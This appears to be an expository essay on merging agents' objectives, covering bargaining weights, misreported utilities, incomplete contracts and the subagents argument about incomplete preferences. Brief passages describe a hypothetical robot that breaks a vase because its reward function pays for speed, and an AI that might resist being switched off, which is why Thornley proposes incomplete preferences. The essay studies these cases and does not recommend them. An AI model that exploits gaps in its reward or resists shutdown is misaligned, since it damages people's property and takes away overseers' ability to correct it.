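Bargaining theory offers ways to choose within that range. John Nash's 1950 solution maximizes the product of the parties' gains over what they would have without a deal. Here it gives A about 74 units and B about 26, which corresponds to a weight of 0.63 for A. But power also affects bargaining, because it can change what each party would have if the talks fail. Suppose A can credibly threaten to destroy B's holdings without losing anything itself. B's fallback drops to zero, and the same formula now gives B only 13 units, fewer than it had before the merger talks.

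| How the parties set the weights | A's weight | Units for A | Units for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No merger | none | 64 | 16 |
| Equally | 0.50 | 50 | 50 |
| In proportion to resources | 0.80 | 94 | 6 |
| Nash bargaining | 0.63 | 74 | 26 |
| Nash bargaining under A's threat | 0.72 | 87 | 13 |

If the parties can't agree on terms, they may end up as rivals. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, describes two states, companies or individuals who could build one machine to serve them both. If joint ownership is unattractive or the bargaining is too complicated, they may each build their own, and then they don't need to decide how a shared machine should weigh their interests.

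Weights also leave some choices unsettled. In the earlier game of insisting and yielding, one player gets 3 and the other gets 2, so with equal weights the weighted total is the same whoever wins. The decision-maker is indifferent between favoring A, favoring B, and tossing a coin, although the parties may care a great deal which it does. Raising A's weight even slightly, from 0.5 to 0.51, makes A win every time. Parties who want an even chance have to write the coin toss into the merger agreement or choose the weights by lot.

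### Misreporting before the merger

Once the weights are fixed, the decision-maker needs to know the parties' utilities, and each party has a reason to misreport its own. In Critch and Russell's main example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. It can give each of them half or give one of them the whole cake. Each values half a cake at 20, a whole cake at 30, and no cake at 0.

With equal weights and honest reports, halving the cake scores 40 and giving it all to one person scores 30, so each gets half. If Alice claims that a whole cake is worth 45 to her, giving it all to her scores highest, and Bob gets none. If Bob also makes this claim, the two options tie, so the robot tosses a coin and each person expects only 15.

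Alice does better by exaggerating, whatever Bob does. She gets 30 instead of 20 if he is honest, and 15 instead of 0 if he exaggerates. The same is true for Bob, so agents who try to escape one social dilemma by merging first face another.

An obvious remedy is to put everyone on the same scale, for example by setting each person's value for a whole cake at 30. Nash's solution goes further by giving the same answer whatever scale each party uses. But Alice can still lie about the value of half a cake relative to a whole one. Suppose half is truly worth 20 to both Alice and Bob, each gets no cake if the talks fail, and Alice claims that half is worth only 12 to her. She now appears to prefer an even chance of the whole cake to a guaranteed half. Nash's solution then gives her half the cake with probability five-sixths and all of it with probability one-sixth. Her true expected utility rises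 from 20 to 21.7, while Bob's falls from 20 to 16.7.

Inspecting an agent's past behavior can reveal some of these lies, but not a rescaled utility function, because rescaling doesn't change the agent's own choices. A false claim about how much Alice values half a cake is easier to test, because her real choices between gambles would contradict it, unless she was already choosing with the merger in mind.

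A party that inflates its utilities before a merger gains in every decision the merged agent makes afterward, so the stakes are higher than in a single trade, where a buyer who understates what an object is worth gains only on that object.

### When the parties disagree about the facts

Now suppose Alice and Bob are honest but disagree about the color of the cake, which neither of them cares about. Alice is 90% sure it is red, and Bob is 90% sure it is green. The robot will see the cake before dividing it.

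Suppose the robot maximizes a fixed weighted sum, with weight *r* on Alice's utility and 1 − *r* on Bob's. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 30*r*, halving it scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 30(1 − *r*). If *r* is between one-third and two-thirds, as it is with equal weights, the robot halves the cake whatever its color, and each person gets a utility of 20.

Alice and Bob would both expect to do better if the robot gave the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27, and so does Bob. No fixed weights can match this for both of them. If *r* is above two-thirds, Alice always gets the cake and Bob gets nothing. If *r* is exactly two-thirds, halving the cake and giving it all to Alice score equally, and Bob gets at most 20 however the robot breaks the tie. Likewise, Alice gets nothing if *r* is below one-third and at most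 20 if it is exactly one-third.

The better policy is a bet, with the cake as the stake. Critch and Russell proved that every Pareto-optimal policy settles such bets by a simple rule: multiply each party's starting weight by the probability that the party had assigned to what the decision-maker has since observed. If the starting weights are equal and the cake turns out to be red, the calculation is:

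- Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.
- Bob's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.
- Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1.

Giving the cake to Alice now scores 27, halving it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 3. If the cake is green, Alice's and Bob's scores swap, so Bob gets the cake.

The rule follows because a Pareto-optimal policy maximizes a weighted sum of the utilities each party expects before seeing the cake. Alice's expected utility is 0.9 times what she gets if the cake is red, plus 0.1 times what she gets if it is green. For Bob, those probabilities are reversed. When the cake is red, the robot only needs to consider the red-cake terms, which are Alice's weight times 0.9 times her utility and Bob's weight times 0.1 times his. Each party's weight is therefore multiplied by the probability that party gave to the observed color. If the parties share beliefs,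 both weights are multiplied by the same number, so their ratio never changes. Harsanyi's fixed weights are this special case.

The decision-maker predicts an action's results using Alice's beliefs when judging how well the action serves Alice, and Bob's beliefs when judging how well it serves Bob. Averaging their beliefs would eliminate the bet. A robot that assigned equal probability to red and green, and kept equal weights, would halve the cake and leave each with 20. This counts against Dai's suggestion that merging AIs would combine their beliefs as well as their utilities, at least if combining means averaging.

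If Alice and Bob disagree only mildly, the robot may still halve the cake. Suppose Alice were 60% sure the cake is red and Bob 60% sure it is green. A red cake would move the weights to 0.6 for Alice and 0.4 for Bob, so giving it all to Alice would score 18, less than the 20 for halving it. In this example, the robot gives one person the whole cake only if each of them is more than two-thirds sure.

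Over a series of decisions, each person's weight comes to depend on how well they have predicted so far. Suppose the robot divides a second cake, and Alice and Bob hold the same opinions about its color as they did about the first. If both cakes are red, Alice's weight is 81 times Bob's. If the first is red and the second green, each has been right once, so their weights are equal again and the robot halves the second cake. Modest differences also add up. If Alice assigns a probability of 0.6 to each of ten successive observations and Bob assigns 0.4, her weight rises from 50% to 98%.

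Alice expects the bet to give her 27 and Bob 3, for a total of 30, and Bob expects the reverse. Halving the cake would have produced a total of 40. Anyone with a single opinion about the color, whatever it is, would therefore conclude that the bet lowers the expected total. It looks good to both parties only because at least one of them is wrong. The bet is still acceptable if the aim is a policy that both will sign, but the lower total is a reason not to describe the policy as better for them overall.

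The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and have already adjusted their own in response. Someone who learns that an equally well-informed person is 90% sure of the opposite would usually become less confident, so the bet might shrink or disappear.

Finally, the loser has to honor the result. Once the robot has seen a red cake, Bob expects to get nothing and would like to cancel the arrangement. Critch and Russell acknowledge that the policy works as a contract only if the parties remain willing to uphold it after its bets are settled. They leave the case where the parties keep some control over the machine for later work. So a merged objective of this kind needs a binding agreement, unless the parties have irrevocably handed everything to a joint successor.

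### When one party is more patient

Parties can agree about every fact and still differ in how much they care about the future. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) gives the example of a two-person household. Constantine has a discount factor of 0.5, meaning he values each day half as much as the day before, and Patience has a discount factor of 0.8. They make decisions together by adding their utilities with equal weights.

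Offered 10 units of utility each today or 15 each tomorrow, Constantine and Patience compare 10 + 10 = 20 with 15 × (0.8 + 0.5) = 19.5, and take the 10 today. If both options are delayed by a day, taking 10 tomorrow is worth 10 × (0.8 + 0.5) = 13 and taking 15 the day after is worth 15 × (0.64 + 0.25) = 13.35, so they plan to wait. When tomorrow comes, they face the original choice again and take the 10. Neither would reverse a plan like this alone, because Constantine would always take the 10 and Patience would always wait for the 15.

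The reversal happens because Constantine cares so little about distant days that Patience's preferences dominate the plans for those days. As the days approach, his preferences count for more. Jackson and Yariv proved that the problem isn't limited to adding utilities. If discount factors differ at all, any method of combining the parties' preferences is time-inconsistent (the group reverses its plans like this), ignores a unanimous preference, or follows only one member. They also asked people in a laboratory to choose for others with different discount factors. Three-quarters of these planners favored the present in the way the theory predicts, and fewer than 2% were consistent over time.

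Millner and Heal (2018) reply in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice* that the theorem assumes the group ranks future options the same way on every date. Without this assumption, the group can keep to its plans by multiplying each member's weight by that member's discount factor every day. After one day, Patience's weight is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5), or about 0.62, and Constantine's is 0.38. Waiting for the 15 is now worth 15 × (0.62 × 0.8 + 0.38 × 0.5), or about 10.3, which is more than 10, so they wait as planned.

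The drawback is that Constantine loses his influence. By the tenth day, Patience has 99% of the weight, although Constantine cares about that day, once it arrives, as much as he cared about the first. Whether this wrongs him depends on how one measures his welfare. Millner and Heal show that the shifting weights are equivalent to constant weights on each person's lifetime utility as seen from the first day. By that measure, Constantine got what he bargained for, since he gave up influence over days he hardly cared about at the time. But if his welfare is measured from the tenth day, he has almost no say in the household's decisions.

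Millner and Heal think that keeping the original plan makes sense for a fixed group of people, and that constant weights are more plausible when membership changes, as it does between generations. The parties need to decide at the start whether to merge their goals as they stand that day or to agree to count everyone equally on every later day. No fixed set of weights does both when the parties differ in patience or in beliefs.

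### How partial merging can backfire

To avoid the difficulties of full merging, agents might instead give some weight to each other's payoffs. Bernheim and Stark (1988) argued in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered* that this can leave everyone worse off, because altruists are easy to exploit and may be so reluctant to punish a betrayal that they can't enforce their agreements.

A two-stage example shows how this happens. Two players first play the prisoner's dilemma from earlier once, with 2 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. They then play a sharing game:

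| | B shares | B does not share |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 8, 8 | 1, 6 |
| **A does not share** | 6, 1 | 2, 2 |

If both players are selfish, the sharing game has an equilibrium in which both share and another in which neither does. The players can use these equilibria to support cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma by agreeing to cooperate first and share afterward, with neither sharing if either defects. A player who cooperates and shares gets 2 + 8 = 10, and a player who defects gets 3 + 2 = 5. The threat is credible because a selfish player who expects the other not to share gets 2 by not sharing and only 1 by sharing.

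Now suppose each player values the other's payoff at 0.3 of its own. If B holds back, A still gets 1 by sharing and 2 by holding back, but B gets 6 if A shares and 2 if A doesn't. A therefore values sharing at 1 + 0.3 × 6 = 2.8 and holding back at 2 + 0.3 × 2 = 2.6, so A shares even if B doesn't. Both players know that both will share whatever happened before, so the threat to hold back after a defection isn't credible. A weight of 0.3 is also below the one-half needed for cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Both players therefore defect, then share, and each ends up with 1 + 8 = 9.

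| Weight on the other's payoff | Can they threaten not to share? | Best total each can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.25 | Yes | 10 |
| Above 0.25 and below 0.5 | No | 9 |
| Above 0.5, including full merging | No, but they don't need to | 10 |

If two agents merged their objectives by gradually raising this weight, they would do worse for a while than when they started.

The example is generous to selfish players, because they can reach 10 but won't necessarily do so. They might instead defect and then refuse to share, which leaves each with 3, while the moderate altruists are sure of 9. The selfish players' threat is also open to renegotiation. After a defection, both would gain by sharing anyway, and if they expect to do that, the threat fails for them too.

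Economists have found the same effect in longer interactions. *Can Altruism Hinder Cooperation?* (Nakao, 2008) models two people who repeatedly give each other gifts. If either cheats, both fall back to giving only what they want to give anyway. Altruism makes cheating less tempting, but it also makes the fallback a milder punishment. Which effect is stronger depends on how the cost of giving rises with the size of the gift. Suppose each person puts a weight of 0.1 on the other's payoff and 0.9 on their own. If the cost is the square of the gift, they give 11% of the ideal amount after someone cheats, so cheating still has serious consequences. If the cost is the fourth power of the gift, small gifts cost almost nothing, and they still give 48% of the ideal amount. In Nakao's examples, altruism always helps cooperation with the squared cost, but with the fourth-power cost, cooperation is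 hardest to sustain at intermediate levels of altruism.

Povey (2011), in *The socially optimal level of altruism*, finds that outcomes are worst just short of full altruism. In his model, islanders finish their drinks one at a time and either walk to a bin or throw the bottle into a neighbor's garden. They deter littering by throwing their own bottles into the garden of anyone who litters. As they become more altruistic, they are less tempted to litter but also less willing to punish. Punishment also hurts them less, because the person being punished is glad that the punisher was spared a walk.

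As islanders care more about each other, the threat of punishment shrinks faster than the temptation to litter. Suppose a bottle does 1 unit of harm, the burden of the walk is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and islanders punish only when they would have thrown the bottle anyway. If they value each other's welfare at 0.9 of their own, they gain at most 0.1 by littering, and the threatened punishment is a loss of about 0.015 per turn, so it takes about seven turns to outweigh the temptation. At 0.99, it takes about 67. Harsher punishments can help, but Povey proved that for any degree of impatience, some level of altruism short of complete makes the litter-free island impossible.

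Altruism can reduce cooperation even when people punish out of anger rather than calculation. Hwang and Bowles (2012), in *Is altruism bad for cooperation?*, model people who contribute to a common project and enjoy punishing those who contribute too little. Over a range of altruism, each person contributes just enough to avoid punishment. Within that range, more altruism makes people more forgiving, so the amount needed to avoid punishment falls, and contributions fall with it. Beyond that range, people contribute more than this amount because they care about the others, and further altruism raises contributions.

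All these results concern agreements that the parties enforce themselves. A court's willingness to punish doesn't depend on how the parties feel about each other. In the earlier contract, a selfish player would cooperate only if defecting meant paying the other player more than 1. A player who values the other's payoff at 0.3 of their own minds the payment less, because the other player receives it, but is also less tempted to defect. The second effect is larger, so any payment above 0.57 is enough. Partial merging and binding agreements can therefore work well together, provided that an outsider enforces the agreement.

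### Shared goals without coordination

Full merging removes the temptation to cheat, but agents who want exactly the same thing can still fail to get it. In the game Hi-Lo, two players each choose High or Low without communicating. Each gets 10 if both choose High, 1 if both choose Low, and nothing if their choices differ.

High, which looks like the obvious choice, is surprisingly difficult to derive from the usual theory of rational choice. A should choose High if B will, and B will if B expects A to, but the same reasoning supports Low. Both pairs of matching choices are Nash equilibria, and A can't work out which to expect just from knowing that B is rational and has the same goal. A could assume that B chooses at random, which makes High worth 5 on average and Low worth 0.5, but that assumption is wrong because B is trying to work out what A will do.

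Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden proposed that people solve Hi-Lo through team reasoning. Each player asks "What should *we* do?" instead of "What should I do, given what the other player will do?" The best pair of choices is High and High, so each player chooses High. Team reasoning changes how players get from a goal to an action, and players can share a goal completely without using it.

Bacharach and Sugden disagreed about when people reason as a team. For Bacharach, it depended on whether a person happened to see the situation as a problem for "us", which some features of a situation encourage more than others. Sugden put more emphasis on assurance. He held that members of a team have reason to do their part only if they have grounds to believe that the others will do theirs. Assurance matters when acting alone would leave the team worse off. Suppose a joint effort gains the team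 10 if both members take part, loses it 4 if only one does, and gains nothing if neither does. If each member takes part whenever they think of the plan, and each thinks of it independently with the same probability, the team gains on average only if that probability is above four-ninths.

A joint successor that controls both actions avoids this difficulty by choosing High for both. Team reasoning also fails for separate agents when two plans are equally good, as in Tilley's matching game. The agents then need a convention or a conversation to choose between the plans. Programmers who train several learning programs on one shared reward face the same problem.

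Agents with a merged objective can also do badly when each knows something the others don't. Imagine two divisions of a merged firm that each make half of a product. Each has an even chance of being ready by the deadline, and knows only about its own half. If both release their halves, the firm gains 10. If only one does, the firm loses 8. Suppose each division releases its half whenever it is ready. A quarter of the time, both do, and half of the time, only one does, so the firm loses 1.5 on average. If the divisions can't communicate, the best plan is never to release anything, even though they want the same result and would follow any plan perfectly. If they can talk, they release only when both are ready, and the firm gains 2.5 on average.

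Unlike a contract, merging removes the incentive to misreport, because divisions that care only about the firm's total have no reason to lie about whether they are ready. The buyer and seller in Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, by contrast, can gain by misstating how much they value the good. Merged divisions can still fail to coordinate if messages get lost. Suppose this happens to one message in ten. The first division reports that it is ready. If the second is also ready, it replies and releases its half, and the first releases its half when the reply arrives. Sometimes the reply gets lost and the second division releases alone, so the average gain falls to about 1.8. Adding another confirmation doesn't solve the problem, because whoever sends the last message can't be sure it arrived.

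Planning also becomes harder. If each division might receive any of ten signals and has two possible actions, it has 1,024 possible rules for matching actions to signals, and the two divisions together have more than a million combinations of rules. The divisions can't judge either rule separately, because the value of each depends on the other. A single decision-maker who saw both signals would only have to pick the best of four joint actions for each of the hundred pairs of signals.

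## Incomplete contracts, ownership, and groups that become one agent

The agreements described so far cover every circumstance. Each of Tennenholtz's programs, for example, has a response to every program it could meet. Most real agreements are incomplete contracts, which leave some circumstances out. The parties can't foresee everything, and writing down even what they do foresee takes time and legal work. Courts also can't enforce terms they can't verify. If a supplier promises to adapt its factory carefully to a customer's needs, a judge may have no way to tell whether it did.

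These gaps cause trouble before anything goes wrong, because people who expect to argue about the terms later act differently now.

### Hold-up

Suppose a supplier can adapt its factory to make a part that fits only one buyer's product. This costs the supplier 6 and makes the part worth 10 more to the buyer, so together they gain 4. No court can distinguish a well-adapted part from a poor one, so they plan to agree on a price when the part is ready. By then the supplier has already spent the 6, and nobody else wants the part. If they bargain equally well, each gets 5 of the 10, so the supplier would lose 1. The supplier expects this, so it doesn't invest, and the gain of 4 is lost.

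Economists call this hold-up, and it can happen without anyone lying or breaking a promise. The buyer might sincerely offer at the start to pay 7, but once the part exists, the buyer can complain about the quality and demand a discount, and the supplier can't prove the complaint wrong. Paying the supplier 3 in advance doesn't help. The supplier keeps the 3 whether or not it adapts the factory, so investing still costs 6 and brings in 5.

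A merged objective would solve the problem. If both companies wanted the largest total, the supplier would compare 10 with 6 and invest, however they later divided the proceeds. Partial merging could also be enough. If the supplier values each unit of the buyer's payoff as much as α units of its own, and they still split the 10 equally, investing is worth 5 + 5α to the supplier, which exceeds 6 when α is above 0.2.

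Companies more often respond by buying each other. The usual example is General Motors' purchase of Fisher Body, its supplier of car bodies, though economists disagree about whether hold-up was the reason.

### What ownership changes

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), Coase asked why companies exist when people could buy everything they need from each other. He answered that using a market is costly, because somebody has to find out the prices and negotiate a contract for each transaction. An employment contract saves much of this work because the worker agrees to follow the employer's directions within certain limits, and the employer fills in the details later. A company grows until organizing one more transaction internally costs as much as buying from outside.

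Oliver Williamson, who developed this theory from the 1970s onward, explained which transactions belong inside a company. Before the supplier invests, the buyer can choose among many suppliers. Afterward, neither can easily switch partners, and they can haggle over every unforeseen change. Inside a single company, a manager can settle such disputes with an order. So the case for merging is strongest when investments are specialized and the future is uncertain.

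On this view, the buyer in the example should acquire the supplier and tell the factory manager to adapt the factory. But if a judge can't tell how carefully the manager did it, head office may not be able to either, and an order to do it well is also an incomplete contract. Williamson also saw that the argument could justify too many mergers. If a merged company could leave its divisions alone whenever that worked best, and intervene only when intervening helped, merging would never do harm and one company might as well run the whole economy.

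Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The costs and benefits of ownership*, explain the limits of merging without assuming that it changes anyone's goals. They distinguish specific rights, which a contract spells out, from residual rights, which cover everything else and belong to the asset's owner. If a contract doesn't mention whether a factory may run at night, the factory's owner decides. But when one party buys these rights, the other loses them and so has less reason to invest.

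Suppose the buyer can also invest 3, for example in training its sales staff, to create 5 in value. For simplicity, assume that whoever owns both businesses keeps all the value the investments create.

| Arrangement | Supplier invests? | Buyer invests? | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate companies, equal split | No | No | 0 |
| Supplier owns both | Yes | No | 4 |
| Buyer owns both | No | Yes | 2 |
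| Complete contract | Yes | Yes | 6 |

While the companies are separate, the buyer has the same problem as the supplier, because it would spend 3 to get 2.5. If the supplier owns both businesses, it gets the full 10 from its own investment, so it invests. The buyer's manager would get nothing from training the staff, so doesn't train them. If the buyer owns both, the buyer trains the staff and the supplier's manager doesn't invest.

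The supplier should therefore buy the buyer's business, even though this sacrifices a gain of 2. If it pays 2 for the business, each side ends up 2 better off than if they had stayed separate. If the buyer's investment had instead cost 6 and created 11, the buyer should have been the owner. It still wouldn't have invested while the companies were separate, because half of 11 is less than 6, but as owner it would have produced a net gain of 5. Grossman and Hart's general rule is that one company buys another when control raises the productivity of its own managers by more than the loss of control lowers the productivity of the other company's managers.

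In practice, ownership usually improves what a party can get if bargaining fails, rather than letting it keep everything. Suppose the supplier owns its factory and could sell the adapted part elsewhere for 4. It won't accept less than 4 from the buyer, so they split the remaining 6 equally, and the supplier gets 4 + 3 = 7. That's more than the 6 it would spend, so it invests.

If the two managers shared the goal of maximizing the total, both would invest under any ownership, and the net gain would be 6. A merged objective can do as well here as a complete contract, while a merger of the companies yields at most 4. The difference of 2 is the kind of agency cost that Dai cited as a drawback of corporate mergers.

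The theory's most vulnerable assumption is that parties can calculate exactly how much they will lose from a gap in their contract but can't write a contract that avoids it. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued in 1999 that people who can foresee their possible payoffs often don't need to describe the circumstances in advance. They can write a contract that asks both sides to report what happened and sets penalties that give each side a reason to report honestly. The usual defense is that the parties would agree to waive the penalties, which would hurt them both, but this is convincing only if they can't bind themselves against renegotiating. A court will usually let two parties change their own contract, whereas a commitment device that nobody can revoke would prevent them from doing so.

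### Goals as incomplete contracts

AI designers face a similar problem. In reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which scores what the system does, and training pushes the system toward higher scores. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare writing a reward function to writing a contract. The designer can't anticipate every situation or put everything that matters into the reward, so the reward function has gaps.

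Suppose a robot gets one point for every box it carries across a room, and somebody leaves a vase in its path. Going around the vase would take longer and earn the robot fewer points, so it knocks the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but that wouldn't protect a laptop left on the floor the next week. A human mover would walk around both, even if the contract mentioned neither, because everybody involved understands that the job doesn't include breaking the customer's things.

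Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw their main lesson from such implied terms. Legal scholars had urged economists to recognize that human contracts rely heavily on outside structure, especially law and culture, to fill their gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose research on AI systems that could reproduce how people connect a particular contract to this structure. Their paper is a research agenda and doesn't show that anyone can build such a system.

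The comparison with the supplier is imperfect because the robot in this example has no separate aim to bargain for. Hold-up happens because both the supplier and the other side bargain for themselves. The robot does what its reward function encourages, and the problem is that this function doesn't express what the designer wanted.

This second kind of gap matters for merged objectives. Dai's two AIs already have utility functions that rank every outcome, so the AIs can combine these functions without leaving anything out. People, companies and states have no such function, so two states building a joint successor would have to describe what they wanted, and the description would have gaps like any other contract. Merging would remove the hold-up problem only for the aims the parties had written down.

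Somebody would also have to hold the residual rights. The designer of the box-carrying robot can at least switch it off and rewrite the reward. The two states would have to bargain over every correction to the successor, each for its own benefit, if they kept the power to correct it. If they gave that power up, the successor would decide for itself how to fill the gaps.

### Can contracts turn a group into one agent?

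Companies that sign a contract usually remain separate agents. But if contracts were cheap, and a group kept signing new ones whenever all its members could gain, would the group eventually behave as if it had a single goal?

John Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, argued that it need not. He considered a committee that makes a change only if every member agrees. The committee has no preference between some pairs of outcomes, and then it keeps whichever it already has. Nobody can exploit it by charging a little for each trade in a cycle that leaves it where it started, because every member must agree to each trade. Wentworth thought that markets work like this, and that human minds might too, with the "subagents" of his title as the committee members.

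Wentworth later changed his mind. Nate Soares, an AI researcher, had pointed out that the members of a committee can make contracts with each other as well as vote. Wentworth and David Lorell (2023) set out the resulting argument in *Why Not Subagents?*, using an example in which they share a pizza. They get a series of random offers to swap their current pizza for another, and either can veto a swap.

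| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. So the pair has no preference between anchovy and either of the other two. No single utility function can describe what the pair does, because it would have to rank anchovy equal to both mushroom and pepperoni, which would make those two equal to each other.

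Before any offers arrive, John and David could sign a contract. John gives up his veto on switching from mushroom to anchovy, and David gives up his veto on switching from anchovy to pepperoni. The pair then has a complete ranking: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

Whether both gain depends on which offers they expect. If they expect frequent chances to swap anchovy for pepperoni but few to swap mushroom for anchovy, David gives up more than he gets. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by making the contract random. A draw at signing determines which vetoes lapse, and John and David set the odds so that they end up with anchovy exactly as often as before.

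Suppose they start with cheese and get three offers, each equally likely to be any of the other four toppings. The table shows their chances, out of 64, of ending up with each topping.

| Vetoes given up | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 9 | 14 | 37 |
| John's only | 1 | 13 | 13 | 37 |
| Both | 1 | 7 | 19 | 37 |
| John's for certain, David's with probability two-thirds | 1 | 9 | 17 | 37 |

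Compared with having no contract, the random contract in the last row moves 3 chances in 64 from mushroom to pepperoni. Both men prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so each one's expected utility rises by 3/64.

If the draw leaves David with his veto, the pair still has no preference between anchovy and pepperoni. But both toppings now rank above mushroom and below sausage, so an observer can treat them as tied without contradiction. A single utility function therefore describes the pair whatever the draw.

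That function is a weighted sum of the kind Harsanyi described. If David's weight is between one-third and two-thirds and John has the rest, the sum ranks the toppings in the order the contract gives when both vetoes lapse. If David's weight is exactly two-thirds, anchovy and pepperoni tie. So drawing lots over the vetoes amounts to drawing lots over the weights.

Wentworth and Lorell generalize the argument. Suppose a group prefers one outcome to another but has no preference between a third outcome and either of them. Some randomized contract will then shift probability from the less preferred of the first two outcomes to the more preferred one. The members have a reason to keep signing such contracts until no such gaps in the group's preferences remain, when the group acts like a single agent with one utility function. Economists generally deny that real markets behave like this. Wentworth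 and Lorell reply that if the economists are right, somebody could make money by arranging the missing contracts and charging a share of the gains.

One answer is that contracts are hard to arrange, for the same reasons that suppliers and buyers end up with incomplete ones. The members may also misrepresent what they want. David could exaggerate his dislike of pepperoni to get better odds. The argument also doesn't determine which contract the members will choose. In the example, if John's veto is certain to lapse, both men gain whenever David's lapses with a probability above five-twelfths. John wants that probability to be 1, while David wants it to be as low as possible. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that this is a bargaining problem and that the bargaining could break down.

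John and David also keep their own tastes. When they have a mushroom pizza and somebody offers anchovy, John still wants to refuse, and only the contract stops him. The pair's single ranking lasts only as long as somebody enforces the contract.

### Beliefs, news and foresight

Wentworth and Lorell present their argument as an intuitive sketch and list several gaps in it.

The argument assumes that John and David agree about which offers are likely. Suppose David expects anchovy to come first and pepperoni later, so he expects to give up an anchovy pizza often. John expects mushroom first and anchovy later, so he expects to make the sacrifices himself. No odds will satisfy both. If their expectations were reversed, each would think the contract favored him and be eager to sign. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might make the argument work when beliefs differ. Critch and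 Russell's weights, which shift toward whoever predicts better, are one way to build in such bets.

A ranking that suits both John and David may also stop suiting them as time passes or they learn something new. If vegetarians often offer sausage in exchange for mushroom, a mushroom pizza is valuable even to people who don't like it. It becomes less valuable as time runs out, or if there turn out to be fewer vegetarians than John and David thought. Wentworth and Lorell propose that the members commit to a policy for responding to news, instead of to a fixed ranking. But a policy that covers every possible piece of news is a complete contract, which the supplier and buyer were unable to write.

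Finally, John and David look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they swap pizzas. They accept or refuse each offer as though it were the last. This makes sense if a designer with foresight sets up a simpler system, or if evolution has shaped such a system. It makes less sense for two people clever enough to draft the contract, and critics of the argument concentrate on this point.

### Avoiding bad outcomes without one ranking

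The philosopher Elliott Thornley had a practical reason to object to the claim that agents always have an incentive to complete their preferences. He had proposed designing AI systems with incomplete preferences so that they wouldn't resist being switched off. A system with no preference between being shut down early or late has no reason to interfere with the switch. If the claim is true, that design might not last.

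In a reply to Wentworth and Lorell, he argued that the problem is the veto rule, not incomplete preferences. He suggested a different rule, which he called Caprice, for choosing between whole sequences of trades. The agent rejects a sequence if another available one is at least as good by all of the agent's rankings and better by at least one. It then chooses arbitrarily among the rest.

Imagine an agent that has a mushroom pizza and ranks pizzas in two ways, by John's utilities and by David's. One person offers to swap the mushroom for anchovy, and another will then swap the anchovy for pepperoni, but nobody will swap mushroom directly for pepperoni. Under the veto rule, the agent refuses the anchovy and keeps the mushroom. Under Caprice, it sees that two trades would get it pepperoni, which is above mushroom in both rankings, so it won't keep the mushroom. It may finish with pepperoni or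 stop at anchovy, and it still has no preference between those two.

Wentworth answered that an agent rarely knows which trades will come later. Thornley replied that it can work with probabilities. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that somebody will later offer pepperoni for anchovy. If it accepts the anchovy and plans to swap again, the expected value under John's ranking is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2, compared with 2 for keeping mushroom. Under David's ranking, it is 2.4, compared with 1. Both rankings favor trading, so the agent trades. If the chance is only 40%, the expected value of trading under John's ranking falls to 1.8. John's ranking then favors keeping mushroom while David's still favors trading, so the agent may do either.

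Thornley accepted a narrower version of Wentworth and Lorell's result: a designer with foresight can sometimes help a short-sighted agent do better by completing its preferences in advance. But this depends on which trades the designer expects. Suppose an agent has to choose between A and B. Half the time, choosing B would later lead to an improved version of A, and half the time, choosing A would later lead to an improved version of B. The agent will miss an improvement half the time whether it always chooses A, always chooses B, or tosses a coin.

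*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Sami Petersen, 2023) turned this line of reply into a set of theorems. It adapted a choice rule from *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley, 2015), which argues that rationality doesn't require complete preferences. Petersen's agent plans ahead and rejects any plan that is worse than another still open to it. It also remembers what it could have had, and uses that to choose among the remaining plans.

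Without this memory, an agent that has no vetoes and treats a lack of preference as permission to swap might trade pepperoni for anchovy and then anchovy for mushroom. Both swaps are allowed, but the agent ends up with mushroom, which it likes less than the pepperoni it started with. Petersen's agent refuses the mushroom because it once had pepperoni. Petersen proved that an agent following his rule never settles for a plan when a strictly better one was available, even when chance affects the outcome. An agent can therefore avoid every dominated plan without having a single utility function, which contradicts the more general of Wentworth and Lorell's claims.

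People disagree about how an agent with incomplete preferences should treat gambles. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two boxes gets a pepperoni pizza and which gets an anchovy pizza, and the left box also gets a free drink. The agent can't compare the two pizzas, even when one comes with a drink, so it has no preference between the boxes' contents however the coin lands. But the left box offers the same chance of each pizza as the right box, plus a drink. Francis and Gustafsson argue in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* that the agent must prefer the left box, while a rival principle allows it to take either. Two people with vetoes would agree to take the left box, because each would expect to do better with it.

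### Do the gaps close anyway?

An agent might avoid bad outcomes and still end up acting as though it had complete preferences. Petersen considers this possibility too, using the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking toward the water, we can predict where it will stop, but this doesn't mean that it prefers water, because it could equally well have gone to the hay.

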